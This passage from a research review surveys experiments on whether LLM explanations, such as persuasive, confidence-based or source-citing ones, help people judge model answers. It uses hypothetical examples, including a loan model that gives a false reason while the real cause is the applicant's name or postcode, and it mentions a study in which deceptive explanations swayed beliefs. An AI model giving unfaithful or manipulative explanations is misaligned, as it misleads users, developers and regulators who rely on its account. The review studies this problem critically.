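Before seeing each of R1's answers, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who claimed to know the solution gave their own answer before judging R1's. The table shows how often each group judged R1's answer correctly.

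| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Chain of thought | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the solution did best with the answer alone, presumably because they could compare it with their own. Seeing arguments for both sides may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement. People who might have solved the problem with more time did best with arguments for both sides, perhaps because they could follow the arguments well enough to weigh them. People who couldn't solve the problem did worse than chance without an explanation, and every kind of explanation helped them.

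These patterns are suggestive at best, because splitting 25 people's judgements into three groups leaves few in each, especially for problems people claimed to know. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and when they claimed to know a problem and saw only an answer, they still misjudged that answer a fifth of the time.

### More and less persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 320 people. GPT-4o read details about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. Three groups of participants saw the prediction with GPT-4o's explanation, which was worded neutrally for one group, somewhat persuasively for another and extremely persuasively for the third. A fourth group saw only the prediction. Each participant made 20 decisions with a table of the person's details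 in view, and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Explanations affected how often people followed the prediction, but the clearest increase came with neutral explanations (p = 0.03 compared with the prediction alone). Reliance tapered off when the language was extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers recognized the exaggerated and manipulative wording as an attempt to pressure them.

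Following GPT-4o's predictions more often didn't make people more accurate, even though the model was right about 70% of the time. In exploratory analyses, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on its wrong predictions.

Suppose explanations led people to follow correct predictions 3 percentage points more often and incorrect ones 7 points more often. If 70% of predictions were correct, people would gain $0.7\times3=2.1$ points of accuracy and lose $0.3\times7=2.1$. They would agree with the system 4.2 points more often, but their accuracy would not change.

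Extremely persuasive language also slowed participants down, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. About 30% of participants made more accurate decisions than GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when the language was persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment is better evidence than Palod and colleagues' study that ordinary explanations can raise reliance without improving decisions. It can't rule out a small effect on accuracy. Participants also got feedback after every decision, so they could learn how reliable GPT-4o was, while a loan officer might wait years for the same information.

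The persuasive explanations also argued for predictions GPT-4o had actually made. Explanations written to mislead might do more harm. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Clues that an answer may be wrong

If a model's confidence is some guide to which of its answers are doubtful, its explanations could convey that confidence to readers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. When the researchers chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy and was a better guide to which answers were right. This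 worked for all three models tested, although people's confidence generally remained less accurate than the models' own.

People's trust in a model can become better calibrated without their decisions becoming more accurate. A reader who is 75% confident in every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers to reject. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

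A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. At 0.80, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one pair out of five. In those pairs, an explanation that accurately conveyed the model's confidence would mislead a reader who used it to choose between the answers.

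*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. Listing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which suggests that editing out a contradiction without correcting the answer may remove a useful warning.

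In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, and the researchers had chosen the sources for their quality. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from how credible the links looked. If so, appearance would do little to protect readers from a model that attaches a respectable link to an unsupported claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

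Readers are even less likely to notice that an explanation is unfaithful. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) found that people trusted a model's responses about equally whatever kind of explanation came with them. But when participants ranked several responses side by side, they preferred those with explanations, especially post-hoc ones, and false explanations lowered their trust.

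Someone using a chatbot usually sees one response at a time, so the result without a comparison is more relevant to ordinary use. Even when they compare responses side by side, readers can only spot explanations that state something false or don't fit the answer. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's name but cites the applicant's high debt, the debt is real and fits the rejection, so readers can't tell that it wasn't the reason.

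### Checking a claim against the evidence

A reader can check whether a model's answer is true without knowing how the model reached it. Warren and colleagues studied this in fact-checking by giving 208 people eight claims each. An open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, used two documents to judge each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or recommend more research, and all of them could open both documents in the same window.

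One group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt.

| Shown with the verdict and certainty | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

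The groups didn't differ significantly in how they used the verdicts. In every group, people used right verdicts nearly 40 points more often than wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the exam experiment. The clearest effect of the explanations was that fewer people read all the evidence. That could save time when an explanation summarizes the documents accurately, but it would be dangerous if the explanation quoted them selectively.

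Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the verdicts successfully regardless of which explanation they saw. This is plausible, since participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The wider gap could also come from easier questions, or from offering "do more research" as the alternative to accepting a verdict.

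An early version of the experiment gives some further support. When the researchers asked only whether a claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit. Prior familiarity with a claim did not affect the final results, but the researchers had already replaced claims that seemed too familiar.

People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were weak. The researchers had hidden the documents' sources, so some participants looked for other signs of quality and found documents with statistics more credible, though made-up statistics might have had the same effect.

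### Explaining why a model is unsure

The explanations of certainty came from a method called CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. It measures a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its possible verdicts,

$$u(X)=-\sum_i P(y_i\mid X)\log P(y_i\mid X),$$

where $X$ is the claim with its evidence and the $y_i$ are "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". With logarithms to base 2, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.16, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 1.36.

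CLUE then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words, to find pairs of phrases that seem important to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model receives the top three pairs and generates an explanation of how they affect its certainty. In a second version, the researchers also shift the model's attention toward those phrases during generation.

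To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted the Correlational Counterfactual Test to check whether explanations mention the inserted words that most change the entropy. Ordinary prompting gave negative correlations for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. CLUE with adjusted attention gave positive ones, from 0.02 to 0.10. The improvement is consistent, but even at 0.10, an explanation's mention of a word is very weak evidence that the word affected the model's certainty.

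The human ratings are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Twelve people ranked three explanations of each verdict, one from ordinary prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68% of the time, which the paper presents as twice the rate for prompting. But random ranking would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, because two of the three came from CLUE. Raters showed a modest preference for CLUE on helpfulness, ranking one of its explanations first 73% of the time. They also slightly preferred the version of CLUE with the lower faithfulness scores.

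One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment illustrates how such an explanation can confuse people. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model's verdict was "False", with 31% certainty. According to the explanation, the model was more certain because of a headline denying that a professor had ever said this, and less certain because of the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in the same headline.

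This might accurately describe the model's reaction to the wording, but the headline doesn't contain conflicting evidence about windmills. The explanation of the verdict was more useful for checking the claim because it noted that, according to the original quotation, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

Participants rated the explanations of certainty 3.8 out of 5 for helpfulness and a bare restatement of the verdict 3.3, but their decisions were no better with the explanations. The researchers had edited some explanations by hand, so the experiment didn't test only what the model wrote. Sun reprints both papers in her doctoral thesis, which treats utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals) as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

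### Judging explanations by the actions they support

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose evaluating self-explanations by their actionability, which is how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest three uses. A model could put technical explanations into words for people without technical training. It could give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor choose. Several models could also argue for different positions while a group of people deliberates.

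Each use needs its own test. In the first test, people would try to interpret an explanation, spot possible errors and decide when to overrule the system or ask for a human review. In the second, researchers would compare decisions made with and without explanations and record accuracy, confidence, time and effort. Transcripts of group discussions could show whether competing arguments led people to consider more possibilities before settling on one. The proposal includes no experiments, but Palod, Marusich and Warren and their colleagues have already run versions of the second test.

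Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they recommend that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, whether or not they describe the model's reasoning. These positions are consistent only if the need for an explanation to be faithful depends on what the reader does with it.

When a doctor is choosing a diagnosis, the arguments are about the patient, so the doctor can check them against the heart trace and the medical literature. A sound argument remains sound even if it played no part in the model's answer. Similarly, participants in the fact-checking experiment could use the windmill quotation without knowing whether it had influenced the model. The concession is therefore too strong for actions like these, provided that the reader can check the argument, which the high school graduates judging R1's answers mostly could not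 do.

The concession is right when someone acts on the explanation's account of the model. For example, if a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but its explanation gives low income as the reason, an applicant who takes a second job and reapplies will be rejected again. A developer who reads the explanation may adjust how the model treats income and leave the real problem in place, and a regulator may look for discrimination in the wrong part of the decision. None of them could detect the mistake from knowledge of lending alone.

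The reliance experiments don't cover such cases, because their participants only had to accept or reject an answer. In a more direct test, applicants would read a model's explanation and revise their applications based on their understanding of it, and researchers would then rerun the model on the revised applications. If the decision stayed the same, interviews could help establish whether the explanation gave the wrong cause or the applicants misunderstood it.
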